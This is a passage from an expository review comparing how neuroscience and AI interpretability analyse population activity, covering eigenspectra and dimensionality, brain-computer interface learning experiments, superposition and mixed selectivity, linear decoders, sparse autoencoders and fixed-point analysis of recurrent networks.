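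This makes the mouse's visual code either more or less high-dimensional than Stringer and colleagues thought, depending on the measure. The participation ratio was 1.68 times what a 1/n spectrum would give, but 357 components explained 75% of the variance, compared with 902 under 1/n. The participation ratio squares the eigenvalues, so it depends mostly on the largest ones, and it is higher here because the first ten are more nearly equal in the bent spectrum. The 75% count depends much more on the tail, which falls faster than 1/n. *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex*, the version published in 2025, describes the code as "substantially lower-dimensional" than earlier work had suggested.

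Human brain scans pose the same problem in a more extreme form. In *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex*, Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner (2025) analysed the brain responses of people who had each seen about 10,000 photographs of natural scenes. The variance followed a power law over almost four orders of magnitude in the number of components, and many of the components were shared between people once the researchers had rotated one person's responses to match another's. They conclude that the dimensionality of visual cortex is "ill-defined", because any estimate mostly reflects how many images and voxels a study used. For one participant, they fitted an exponent of 1.6. A spectrum that followed this exponent from its first component onwards would have a participation ratio of no more than about 4.5, even with infinitely many components. Depending on the measure, one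 could therefore describe the same data as having an unlimited number of dimensions or only a few.

They also warn that the exponent depends on the estimator, so their value of 1.6 is not comparable to the mouse values. The shape of the mouse spectrum is still somewhat disputed. The conference abstract *Spatial-scale invariant properties of visual cortex in mammals* applies their type of estimator to human and mouse data and reports a power law over more than a thousand dimensions in both.

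Relative dimension seems easier to measure than absolute dimension. *Stimulus-Driven Population Activity Patterns in Macaque Primary Visual Cortex* compared responses to different movies in two monkeys, using 61 neurons from one and 81 from the other. It measured dimension as the number of components needed to explain 90% of the variance. When the researchers repeated the analysis on random subsets of the neurons, the order of the movies by dimension stayed consistent over a wide range of subset sizes. An experimenter can therefore reasonably claim that one movie evokes higher-dimensional activity than another without knowing the dimension of either.

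### A manifold that limited learning

A spectrum describes how activity varies, but not whether the animal could produce other patterns if it needed to. Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014), in *Neural constraints on learning*, tested whether it could by using a brain–computer interface, a device that turns recorded activity into the movement of a cursor. Two rhesus macaques steered the cursor to one of eight targets by changing the activity of 85 to 91 units in the motor cortex. The experimenters chose the rule that converted activity into cursor velocity, so they knew which patterns would succeed.

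At the start of each day, they used factor analysis to find ten directions that captured how the units naturally rose and fell together. Factor analysis is related to PCA, but it separates the variation units share from the variation private to each. They called the flat, ten-dimensional subspace defined by these directions the intrinsic manifold. They then changed how neural activity moved the cursor in one of two ways. In some sessions, the monkey could regain control with its usual activity patterns if it learned where each one now moved the cursor. In others, it needed patterns outside the manifold, in which units varied together in new ways.

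Both changes made the monkeys perform worse at first. Over the following hours, they largely recovered when the required patterns lay inside the manifold, but recovered little when the patterns lay outside it. When the experimenters restored the original mapping after the inside changes, the monkeys briefly performed badly because they had adapted to the new mapping. There was no such drop after the outside changes, which suggests that the monkeys had learned little. Sadtler and colleagues checked that the two types of change initially impaired performance equally, rotated the mapping by similar angles and required similar adjustments from individual units.

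This is much stronger evidence than a spectrum, because the ten directions found by dimensionality reduction predicted the outcome of an intervention, and so showed something about what this circuit could do. Barrett and colleagues take the experiment to show that low-dimensional manifolds are functional structure rather than a by-product of correlations. Their summary that animals "could not adapt otherwise" goes too far, because Sadtler and colleagues found only that, within hours, the monkeys were less able to learn patterns outside the manifold, and expected practice over several days to help.

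They also say they don't know the true dimension of motor cortex. Their estimates for single days ranged from 4 to 16, and they thought the number probably depends on what the animal is doing. *Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour* gives two possible reasons for low-dimensional activity in the brain. The connections within a circuit may restrict the activity, or the experiment may be too simple to bring out more dimensions. With eight targets, for instance, the average responses can differ in at most seven directions, even if the brain is capable of more.

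Barrett and colleagues point out that if neural activity is low-dimensional and spread across many neurons, a small number of measurements is enough to decode it, because each neuron carries some information about the few underlying variables. This would explain how ninety units out of many millions can control a cursor. It is also the best argument for using dimensionality reduction on brains, and it depends on neurons having correlated activity rather than on how many neurons there are.

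### Spectra and dimensions in artificial networks

Early evidence of simple structure in artificial networks mostly concerned their weights. Barrett and colleagues cite work from 2013 that predicted most of a network's parameters from about 5% of them, and ablation studies that removed more than 85% of parameters with little loss of performance. These results are weak evidence about the dimension of activity. For example, a layer that copies each input to one output has simple weights, but its activity can vary in as many directions as the input does.

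Researchers can compute the same spectra for network activity as for brain activity, usually without having to correct for noise. Early studies reported exponents near 1 in networks trained on visual tasks, but later ones have found a range of values across networks and species. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* found an exponent close to 1 in the primary visual cortex of macaques, though from only 166 neurons and with cross-validated PCA. It also reports that making artificial networks more robust brought their spectra closer to the macaque's. Whether a network matches a brain's spectrum may therefore depend on how it was trained, so dimension is a poor candidate for a property that all such systems share. A matching exponent also would not show that two systems represent the same things, because the spectrum measures how much variance each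 component has, not what it responds to.

In an artificial counterpart to the monkey experiment, *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* trained a recurrent network on a similar task with eight targets, then abruptly changed the decoder that turned its activity into movement. Errors were higher after changes that took activity outside the manifold than after changes within it. The parallel is loose because changes within the manifold did not disrupt the network's performance, whereas the monkeys got worse after both types of change, and Sadtler and colleagues had deliberately made the initial impairment equal. Their result concerns how well the animals recovered, so higher error in the network is not by itself the same finding.

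### Components that noise and smoothness produce

PCA returns components even when a table has no structure to find. A tutorial on brain data, Bonner Lab's *Dealing with noisy data*, fills a table of 500 stimuli and 500 neurons with random numbers. All the true eigenvalues are equal, so the participation ratio should be 500. But with a finite number of stimuli some units rise and fall together by chance, and the measured spectrum slopes downwards. For random numbers of this kind, with N units and S stimuli, the participation ratio comes out at about

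PR ≈ N × S / (N + S)

which is 250 for the tutorial's table. With only 50 stimuli it would be 45. The units are just as independent as before, but they now look as though they shared a few dozen underlying causes.

False components are harder to spot in smooth data, because they look meaningful. Suppose 1,000 independent units each drift at random, taking a small step up or down at every moment, so that each unit's activity changes little from one moment to the next. PCA on a long recording of these units gives a first component that follows half a cosine wave over the whole recording, a second that follows one full wave, a third that follows one and a half, and so on. The eigenvalues are proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, so the first component accounts for 61% of the variance and the second for 15%. The participation ratio is about 2.5. The first two components trace a clean arc when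 plotted against each other.

A researcher who saw this arc in brain recordings could easily mistake it for the path of a computation through a two-dimensional space. The waves appear because slow waves summarize any gradual change with the fewest components. Adding more units would not help, because it only makes the waves cleaner.

The remedy is to run the same analysis on data that have the suspect property but not the structure being tested for. Gauthaman and colleagues shuffled their image labels 5,000 times, and the spectrum fell to zero on average, as expected if the variance came from the images. A control for drift would have to simulate unrelated units that are as smooth as the real ones and check whether the arc still appears. Shuffling the time points of a recording would not work, because it would destroy the smoothness too.

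### Large variance and large importance

Even a genuine component need not matter to the system in proportion to its variance. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, built networks in which they could check this, because they knew exactly what each network had to compute. One small network received 32 inputs, each 0 or 1, and had to report two features through separate outputs. The easy feature was the value of a single input, A. The hard one was whether an odd number of four other inputs were on:

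easy = A

hard = (W + X + Y + Z) mod 2

After training, the network computed both features perfectly on new inputs. Each feature determined one output through a final linear step, so both played the same role at that point. The researchers then measured how much of the variance in the final hidden layer's activity each feature could explain. *Representation biases*, a later paper by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), gives the figures as over 50% for the easy feature and around 5% for the hard one.

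One direction holds more than half of the variance, so the participation ratio of this layer cannot exceed 4, however many units the layer has. A plot of the first two components shows two distinct clusters, one for each value of A, but the hard feature is not visible. Someone who saw only this plot would conclude that the network does something very simple. The hard feature appears in later components, but a researcher who did not already know about it would have little reason to look there.

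Part of the bias comes from the order of learning. The network learns the easy feature almost at once, and oddly, the variance it takes up keeps growing afterwards, especially while the network is learning the hard feature. When the researchers trained the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but did not close. The rest of the bias seems to arise because a nonlinear feature can be computed in several ways. For example, "one or the other but not both" can be computed as "either, and not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first", and the two methods produce different patterns in the units. When the researchers trained the hard feature first and also counted every pattern of its relevant inputs, the gap vanished.

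Lampinen and colleagues found similar biases in convolutional networks and in transformers, where features that the model outputs earlier also tend to take up more variance. They add that the network's design, the training method and the task interact, and that the bias can shrink or reverse. The experiments needed artificial features to make the features' roles equal, so we can't assume the gaps would be the same size in large language models.

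A more general reason to distrust variance in artificial networks is that rescaling a unit's weights can change its variance without changing the function the network computes. If a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias are divided by 10, its output also shrinks to a tenth. Multiplying its outgoing weights by 10 compensates exactly, so every later layer receives the same input as before. But the unit's variance has fallen by a factor of 100, and PCA might now drop the unit altogether.

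Large variance probably means somewhat more in brains than in artificial networks, because neurons are noisy, which makes weak signals hard to read. Pospisil and Pillow found that the signal-to-noise ratio of the first ten components of mouse visual cortex was on average 7.7 times that of a single neuron, so a later brain area could read those components far more easily. They are therefore good candidates for the signals the mouse uses, but what they represent is unclear, since standard models of early vision often explained less than a quarter of the variation in the first component.

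The bias also affects methods other than PCA. Lampinen and colleagues used RSA to compare a network trained on both features with networks trained on only one. The network trained on both looked very similar to those trained on only the easy feature and very different from those trained on only the hard one. Some networks trained only on hard features resembled each other less than they resembled networks trained on easy ones. Gauthaman and colleagues make a related criticism of RSA in brain research, arguing that a few high-variance components largely determine its result.

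Researchers do not yet know whether brains favour simple features in the same way. If they do, neuroscientists would need to revise some common practices. When they test a model of the brain, they often measure how well one person's brain activity predicts another's and treat that as the best score any model could reach, because they assume the rest is noise. Lampinen and colleagues object that some of the rest could be important features that the two brains compute in different ways. A model could then reach the supposed best possible score by matching only the simple features.

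## Distributed coding and the reading of whole populations

PCA and decoding both use every column of the activity matrix at once, which makes sense when information is spread across many units. If each unit stood for one thing, a researcher could read the units one by one. Brains and artificial networks both spread information across units, but this can happen in more than one way, and the right method depends on how a given system does it.

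### Localised, sparse and distributed codes

A localised code gives each item its own unit, whereas a distributed code represents each item as a pattern across many units, each of which takes part in many patterns. A sparse code lies between the two, with only a small share of the units active for any one item, though different items can share units. Ten units that are either on or off can represent 10 items if each item has its own unit, 45 if each item switches on a different pair, and 1,024 if every pattern represents a different item.

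According to *Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function With Generative Modeling* (2024), most neurons in sensory areas are fairly inactive at any moment, which points to a sparse code. Good examples of localised codes are hard to find. The best known is the "Jennifer Aniston neuron", but in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) point out that it also responded to pictures of Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*. Limited testing can make a sparse code look localised. A neuron that responds to one item in a hundred will usually respond to one or none of 80 test pictures, and if it responds to one, a researcher might take it for a detector of that item alone.

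### Mixed selectivity

A neuron with mixed selectivity responds to combinations of variables, such as an object and the task in which it appears. Superposition, a term from interpretability, means that a network as a whole represents more features than it has units. Superposition forces some units to respond to several features, but units can also do this without superposition. Suppose a network represents two features, a and b, with two units, one responding with a + b and the other with a − b. Both units are mixed, but the network is not in superposition because it has as many units as features. The sum of the responses is 2a and the difference is 2b, so each feature can be recovered exactly.

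Mixing becomes more useful when it is nonlinear. Suppose a and b are each 0 or 1, and the next stage has to respond when exactly one of them is 1. If it receives only a unit for a and a unit for b, no weighted sum will do. The sum would have to lie above the threshold for (1, 0) and (0, 1) and below it for (0, 0) and (1, 1). But the sums for the first two cases always add up to the same total as the sums for the other two, so this is impossible. A unit that responds with a + b would not help, since it only provides another weighted sum of a and b. A unit for the product ab solves the problem:

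exactly one = a + b − 2ab

| a | b | ab | a + b − 2ab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

An ordinary artificial unit can compute this product. With weights of 1 and 1, a bias of −1 and a ReLU, it outputs 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. The four cases lie in a plane when described by a and b alone. Adding the unit's output as a third dimension moves (1, 1) out of that plane, so a linear readout can separate any group of the cases from the rest.

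Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, found this kind of mixing in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, which is important for flexible behaviour. They analysed 237 neurons from two monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw two different objects from a set of four, one after the other, and after a delay had to either recognise the sequence or reproduce it with eye movements. The 12 possible sequences and two tasks gave 24 conditions. One neuron responded when a particular object came first, and responded more strongly during the recognition task.

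Neuroscientists normally call a neuron selective for the task if its average response differs between the two tasks. Rigotti and colleagues added noise that made these averages equal for every neuron but preserved the differences between individual conditions. A decoder could still identify the task from the population's activity, although tuning curves for single neurons would not have shown it. The decoder's accuracy was at chance early in the trial and rose as the monkey had more to remember. It also rose with the number of neurons.

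They then counted how many ways of dividing the 24 conditions into two groups a linear classifier could learn. There are 2²⁴ such divisions, or about 16.8 million. As the number of neurons grew, the count approached this maximum, which corresponds to 24 dimensions. Simulated neurons that each coded a single variable produced fewer than 8 dimensions. To study populations larger than 237 neurons, they created more by relabelling the objects in real responses, so the largest counts are partly extrapolations.

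When the monkeys made mistakes in the reproduction task, the dimension fell, although the decoder could still identify the two objects as accurately as on correct trials. The difference in dimension between correct and error trials persisted when the researchers subtracted the linear part of each neuron's response, but became negligible when they subtracted the nonlinear part. Nonlinear mixing was therefore correlated with success, but the experiment did not manipulate the mixing, so something else, such as a lapse of attention, might have caused both the errors and the loss of dimension.

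Later work complicates this picture. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal* reports only limited nonlinear mixing in both prefrontal and parietal cortex, though more in prefrontal cortex. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* reports that when monkeys compared numbers, some neurons responded only to a number, its order or the decision, while others responded to combinations of these.

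Artificial networks have mixed units too. *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation* reports that about 22% of the units in a trained recurrent network responded to both the task rule and the stimuli. But mixing doesn't require much training. In a reservoir network, the connections among the units are random and fixed, and training changes only the readout. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* reports mixed selectivity in 99.9% of the 1,000 units of such a network. Mixed units in both a brain and an artificial network are therefore weak evidence that the task shaped them in similar ways.

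### Superposition

Suppose a network has two units but needs to represent three features. It can assign each feature a direction, with the three directions 120 degrees apart:

w₁ = (1, 0)
w₂ = (−1/2, √3/2)
w₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

The overlap between two directions is their inner product, the sum of the products of their entries. For w₁ and w₂ it is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5, and the other two pairs overlap by the same amount. If only feature 1 is present, with a strength of 1, the activity is (1, 0). Its inner products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two negative values are interference. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a ReLU removes them, so the network recovers the feature exactly.

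With features 1 and 2 both present, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. After the ReLU, the right two features remain, but at half strength. If all three are present equally, their directions cancel and the activity is (0, 0), the same as when nothing is present. No decoder can tell these two cases apart. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate the problem by assigning the three directions to red, green and blue, so that a dark red and a salmon pink produce identical activity. If colours contain at most two primaries, each colour has its own pattern, but the network can no longer represent salmon or white. Superposition therefore relies on features being sparse, meaning that few are present at once.

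Ordinary training can produce such arrangements. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions and recover them with a ReLU. When the features were usually present, the networks kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the others, much as PCA would. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the networks stored four features as two opposite pairs. At 90%, they stored all five in a pentagon. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so larger networks have room for far more features. However, Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far their results apply to real networks.

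Superposition and nonlinear mixed selectivity affect dimension in opposite ways. The monkeys' neurons turned three variables into up to 24 dimensions, which makes almost any grouping easy for a linear readout. Superposition represents many features in few dimensions, which causes interference. Either would make a single unit's responses confusing, so a researcher can't tell from those responses which one is present. Superposition is especially hard to establish in a brain, because researchers would need a list of the features to compare with the number of neurons.

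### Selective units and important units

If information is distributed, a unit with clear tuning may not matter much. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this in networks that classify images. They borrowed a measure of selectivity from neuroscience:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activity for the class that excites it most, and μ_rest is its average for all the other classes. A unit with averages of 8 and 2 scores 0.6, and a unit that responds to only one class scores 1. The researchers then set units to zero one at a time and measured how much worse the network performed. In convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at many places in an image, they silenced all the copies of a unit together.

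In a network trained on handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from silencing it was only 0.095. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so silencing the more selective units tended to do less damage. The selectivity index gives a low score to a unit with a little information about every class, so Morcos and colleagues repeated the analysis with mutual information, which counts information about any class, and got similar results.

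A selective unit can be critical for one class yet have little effect on overall accuracy. If a network distinguishes 1,000 equally common classes and losing a unit makes it miss every example of one class, overall accuracy falls by only 0.1 percentage points. Barrett and colleagues report that Zhou and colleagues later examined the class most harmed by each ablation and found a significant but weak correlation, about 0.22 in magnitude. Some highly selective units were critical for a single class, but many others were unimportant.

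Other kinds of selectivity may matter more. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) cites a study in which silencing units tuned to the orientation of edges hurt performance more than silencing less tuned ones. It also warns that silencing one unit can mislead if others carry the same information. The importance of selectivity may also change during training. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) finds that class selectivity is important for learning in the early stages.

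### Whether single units are privileged

Researchers would have little reason to study single units if those units were arbitrary directions in the space of activity. Elhage and colleagues call a set of axes privileged when something about the network's design makes them special. A transformer's residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to, has no privileged axes. An engineer could rotate all these vectors and adjust the weights around them to undo the rotation. The network would compute exactly the same thing, but every unit would have different tuning.

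A ReLU acts on each unit separately, so the choice of axes matters. It turns the activity (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the activity by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged. Rotating it back then gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0), so the rotation has changed what the network computes.

By the same criterion, single neurons in a brain are privileged, since each has its own threshold and sends its own spikes. Voxels are not privileged, because the scanner's grid sets their boundaries. A layer of ReLU units resembles a population of neurons in this respect, but the residual stream does not, so the usual contrast between brains and artificial networks is too coarse here.

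Privileged axes encourage features to line up with single units, but Elhage and colleagues stress that features often don't. The next stage takes weighted sums of the units' activity, so it can read a feature along any direction. Researchers therefore have good reason to inspect single neurons in cortex or single units in a ReLU layer, but not to assume that each feature corresponds to one neuron or unit.

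### How decoders read a population

A linear decoder predicts a feature y from the responses r of N units:

ŷ = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_N r_N + c

Training chooses the weights and the constant c that minimise

Σ(y − ŷ)² + λΣw²

The first sum runs over the rows of the activity matrix. The second runs over the weights and penalizes large ones, which makes the decoder less likely to fit noise. The test on unused rows is essential because with more columns than rows, a linear decoder can usually fit any labels perfectly, including random ones.

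Decoders are useful for studying brains partly because neurons are noisy. Suppose each neuron responds more strongly to one stimulus than to another, by an average of 0.2 standard deviations of its noise. A decoder that reads one neuron, with its threshold midway between the two average responses, identifies the stimulus correctly 54% of the time. If the decoder adds up the responses of 100 such neurons, the difference between the averages grows 100-fold, but independent noise grows only tenfold. The averages are then 2 standard deviations apart, and the decoder is correct 84% of the time. The improvement is smaller if the neurons share some of their noise.

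Artificial networks usually lack the noise of biological neurons, but a feature may still lie along a direction that matches no single unit. Distributed coding is therefore a good reason to use decoders on both, though decoders help for partly different reasons in each.

*Adaptation supports short-term memory in a visual change detection task* reports that decoders trained on 57 to 310 neurons from the visual cortex of mice identified which of eight images an animal saw with 86.7% accuracy, and whether the image had changed with 79.4%. Accuracy levelled off at about 100 neurons. Neurons whose responses differed most when the image changed tended to get larger weights in the decoder for change. The researchers found a similar relationship in two models of the task. Artificial networks have an advantage here, because the researchers could examine the weights the models themselves use to connect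 hidden units to the output, rather than the weights of a decoder they had trained.

A poor score from a linear decoder does not show that information is missing. In an example from Shi and colleagues, two features f₁ and f₂, each either 0 or 1, share one unit that responds with f₁ − f₂. The best linear regression explains only half of the variance of each feature, however rare the features are. A decoder with a ReLU explains a proportion

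1 − p/(1 − p)

where p is the probability that a feature is present. This is 89% for p = 0.1 and 99% for p = 0.01. Even a simple threshold would help: a classifier that reports f₁ whenever the unit exceeds 0.5 is wrong only when both features are present. "Linear probe" can mean either a regression or a classifier, and in superposition the choice can decide whether a feature seems to exist.

### Information that can be decoded but may not be used

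High decoding accuracy is also easy to overinterpret. In the prefrontal recordings, a linear decoder could learn almost any of the 16.8 million ways of dividing the conditions, including divisions with no meaning for the task. The monkeys surely did not use all of them. Researchers can decode more from a population with more dimensions, so a successful decoder is weaker evidence of what the animal does with the information.

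In *Finding decodable information that can be read out in behaviour*, Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson (2018) looked for information in the human brain that people might use to categorise objects. They used two sets of brain scans, each from 15 people who viewed pictures of objects. For each voxel, they trained a linear classifier on activity in the surrounding cluster of voxels, for example to separate animate from inanimate objects. If the classifier succeeded on new data, that cluster contained decodable information.

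They then measured how far the activity evoked by each object lay from the classifier's boundary between the categories. If the brain uses a similar boundary, objects close to it should be ambiguous, and people should take longer to categorise them. The researchers compared these distances with the reaction times of 50 other people for each kind of categorisation.

| Distinction | Voxels with decodable information | Voxels where distance predicted reaction time |
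|---|---|---|
| Animate or inanimate, first experiment | 11,745 | 6,410 for animate, 0 for inanimate |
| Animate or inanimate, second experiment | 8,824 | 2,015 for animate, 0 for inanimate |
| Face or body | 10,661 | 226 for faces, 0 for bodies |
| Human or animal | 4,863 | 0 for either |

The two experiments scanned different parts of the brain with voxels of different sizes, so the numbers are comparable only within a row. In the first experiment, the number of voxels where the distances for animate objects predicted reaction times was a little over half the number with decodable information. The distances for humans and animals did not predict reaction times in any voxel, although thousands of voxels had information about the distinction between them.

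A zero in this table does not prove that the brain ignores the information, because the reaction times came from different people than the brain scans did, and the people in the scanner were doing an unrelated task. Grootswagers and colleagues caution that a correlation with reaction time does not establish that the activity causes the behaviour. It shows only that the information is in a form that a linear readout could use.

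Another approach is to compare correct responses with mistakes. *Decoding the Brain* describes an early brain-imaging study by Williams and colleagues, who reasoned that if people used information about an object's shape, that information should be easier to decode on trials they got right. But a task can require information that is no easier to decode on correct trials. Rigotti and colleagues could decode the objects equally well whether or not the monkeys made a mistake, even though the monkeys had to remember the objects to do the task. The mistakes may have arisen at a later step, such as combining the objects with their order.

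Interpretability researchers have found the same gap in language models. Hu and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Ravichander and colleagues for their claim that such models encode linguistic properties they don't need. They also cite Elazar and colleagues, who found in the same year that a probe's accuracy does not necessarily show how much the model's behaviour depends on the information.

The most direct remedy is to remove the information and see what changes. If a decoder reads a feature along a direction v of length 1, the researcher can subtract the part of the activity r that lies along it:

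r′ = r − (r·v)v

In the small table of four pictures, the direction for "animal" was (0.71, −0.71, 0). Removing it turns the cat's row from (8, 2, 5) into (5, 5, 5), and the rows for the dog, the car and the truck become (5, 5, 5) too. The network can then no longer tell a cat from a dog, or an animal from a vehicle. If its performance drops, the researcher cannot tell which of these lost distinctions mattered. A good test therefore needs a prediction about which behaviours should change and which should not. Removing a direction from an animal's brain activity would require controlling many neurons at once in the right pattern, so neuroscientists more often rely on links between neural activity and behaviour.

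### Sparse autoencoders

A decoder can find only features that the researcher has thought to label. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels to describe a layer's activity r as a combination of a few features. An encoder computes the strength z of each feature, and a decoder rebuilds the activity from those strengths:

z = ReLU(W_enc r + b)
r̂ = W_dec z + c

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. As *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) sets out, training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total strength of the features:

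|r − r̂|² + λΣz

The penalty matters because many combinations of strengths can produce the same activity. With the three directions at 120 degrees, strengths of (1, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 1) both produce the activity (1, 0). Their totals are 1 and 4, so the penalty favours the explanation with a single feature. PCA could not find these three directions, because it returns at most two components for two units and places them at right angles.

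In theoretical models, sparsity also reduces the number of units a network needs. Shi and colleagues report that for a single linear map to recover every combination of k active features, the number of units must grow almost as fast as k². For methods that search for a sparse explanation, the number grows roughly in proportion to k, apart from a logarithmic factor. The encoder of a sparse autoencoder computes a weighted sum and a nonlinearity in one step, without such a search. A sparse autoencoder also depends on the network having sparse features that lie along fixed directions, which distributed coding alone does not guarantee.

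The underlying idea came from neuroscience, where Olshausen and Field proposed sparse coding in the 1990s to explain why neurons in the primary visual cortex respond to edges. They suggested that the brain describes images with as few active neurons as possible, and their sparse features were meant to model individual neurons. Interpretability researchers instead look for sparse features in the combined activity of many units, because the units are not sparse enough to read directly.

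Researchers have begun to take the newer method back to brain data. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) inserts a sparse autoencoder into POYO+, a transformer trained on calcium recordings, which track neurons' activity through fluorescence. The autoencoder rebuilds the transformer's internal activity, and a linear readout then predicts variables such as the animal's pupil position and running speed. This can test whether the sparse description keeps the information needed to predict behaviour. Passing that test would validate the features as a description of the transformer, but would not show that the animal's neurons use them, since the transformer could combine the recordings in ways the brain does not.

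*Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain* (2025) uses sparse autoencoders to relate features of a deep learning model to brain activity. If a feature rises and falls with activity in a brain region, the model and the region contain related information. As with any decoder, further evidence is needed to show that the brain uses that information.

Features from brain data are also harder to name. An interpretability researcher can collect the passages of text that most strongly activate a language model's feature and see what they have in common. *Beyond Black Boxes* notes that neural recordings have no ready-made vocabulary like that of text, which makes it hard to find patterns that stay consistent across sessions, animals and brain regions.

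### Different features from the same activity

An autoencoder can reconstruct a network's activity perfectly without finding the features the network uses. For example, a network might store ten colours and ten shapes as 20 perpendicular directions, and represent each object by adding one colour to one shape. An autoencoder with 20 features can describe a red square as "red" plus "square", each with a strength of 1. One with 100 features can have a separate direction for "red square", halfway between the two, with a strength of 1.41. Both reconstruct the activity exactly. Training penalises the sum of the strengths, which is 2 in the first case and 1.41 in the second, so it favours the combined features if there is room for them, even though the network stores colour and shape separately.

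Data can also create ambiguity. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together, no method based only on reconstruction can reliably separate them without further assumptions. This is a particular concern in animal experiments with few conditions. If a red light always comes with a high tone, one feature for the pair explains the activity as well as two separate features would.

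These problems also appear in practice. Hu and colleagues cite Leask and colleagues (2025) to show that sparse autoencoders do not decompose a model's activity in a unique way. Even retraining the same autoencoder from different random weights can change the features. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) cites evidence that how often this happens depends on the design, with ReLU autoencoders giving more consistent features than some that keep only a fixed number of the strongest ones. Shi and colleagues add that high scores on common tests are weak evidence, because autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several of those tests.

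Hu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Gerasimov and colleagues in which individual features varied between autoencoders but the subspaces they occupied were reproducible. Two autoencoders might find different pairs of directions in the same plane. A researcher who compared a brain with an artificial network feature by feature could mistake a difference between two runs of the method for a difference between the systems. Comparing the planes would avoid that mistake, but the researcher would lose the individual, nameable features that made sparse autoencoders attractive.

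## Nonlinearity, linear approximation and ablation

In a linear system, effects add. If one input raises the output by 2 and another raises it by 3, the two together raise it by 5, and each has the same effect whatever else is going on. Nonlinearity removes both guarantees. Take a ReLU unit that receives a stimulus x and a signal c from the context:

r = ReLU(x + c)

When c is 0, raising x from 1 to 2 raises the response from 1 to 2. When c is −3, the same change leaves the response at 0, because the sum is negative either way. A researcher who measured the unit's tuning only with c at −3 would conclude that it ignores the stimulus. Starting from x = 1 and c = −3, raising either x or c by 2 has no effect, but raising both by 2 increases the response to 2.

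Neurons and artificial units both have thresholds, so this problem arises in both. Nonlinearity is a reason to be cautious about tuning curves and decoders from a single context, and about experiments that silence one unit at a time, but it doesn't by itself justify any particular method. Researchers in both fields mainly deal with it either by studying a region of activity small enough for the system to behave almost linearly, or by changing the system and measuring what happens.

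### Fixed points and slopes

Any smooth curve looks straight from close enough. Near a point x, a small change δ therefore has a nearly linear effect, set by the slope f′(x):

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + f′(x)·δ

In a recurrent network, the most useful places to do this are fixed points, patterns of activity that stay the same from one moment to the next. A single unit that feeds back onto itself is enough to show why:

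xₜ₊₁ = tanh(2xₜ)

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that squeezes any number into the range between −1 and 1. This unit has three fixed points.

| Fixed point | Slope | What happens to a small deviation |
|---|---|---|
| −0.96 | 0.17 | Shrinks to about a sixth at every step |
| 0 | 2 | Doubles at every step |
| 0.96 | 0.17 | Shrinks to about a sixth at every step |

A fixed point is stable if its slope lies between −1 and 1, so the outer two are stable and the middle one is unstable. Activity that starts at 0.1 goes through 0.20, 0.38, 0.64, 0.85 and 0.94 and settles at 0.96. Activity that starts at −0.1 settles at −0.96. The unit is therefore a one-bit memory for the sign of its starting value, and the three slopes are enough to work this out without running the unit. But the linear approximation is only accurate near the fixed point where it is made. For activity that starts at 0.1,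 the approximation around 0 gives 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6, which is close for two steps and then far too high.

With many units, the slope becomes a matrix of slopes, the Jacobian. Its eigenvectors are patterns of activity that grow or shrink independently of one another. A fixed point can then be a saddle, stable in some directions and unstable in others, like a mountain pass, where the ground rises on two sides and falls on the other two.

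### Fixed points in trained networks

Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, turned this into a method for recurrent networks that training had produced and nobody understood. They described a network by an equation for its rate of change, ẋ = F(x), so that fixed points are the places where F is zero. Running a network until it settles finds the stable fixed points but misses the saddles. They therefore searched for states that minimise

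q(x) = ½|F(x)|²

which is half the squared speed of the activity. They started the search from many states that the network passed through in normal operation. It also finds slow points, where the activity drifts very little. A linear approximation still works around a slow point as long as its linear term outweighs both the drift and the curvature.

One of their networks had 1,000 units, three inputs and three outputs. Each input occasionally sent a pulse of +1 or −1, and the matching output had to hold the sign of the latest pulse, so the network needed eight memories. From 600 starting states, the search found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each memory. Sixteen were saddles with a single unstable direction. Sussillo and Barak tested one of these saddles by varying the size of an input pulse between 0 and 1. As the pulse grew, the activity came closer to the saddle before returning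 to the old memory, until a large enough pulse moved it to the new one. The other two fixed points had four unstable directions each and no obvious use, so the method can find structure that plays no part in the task.

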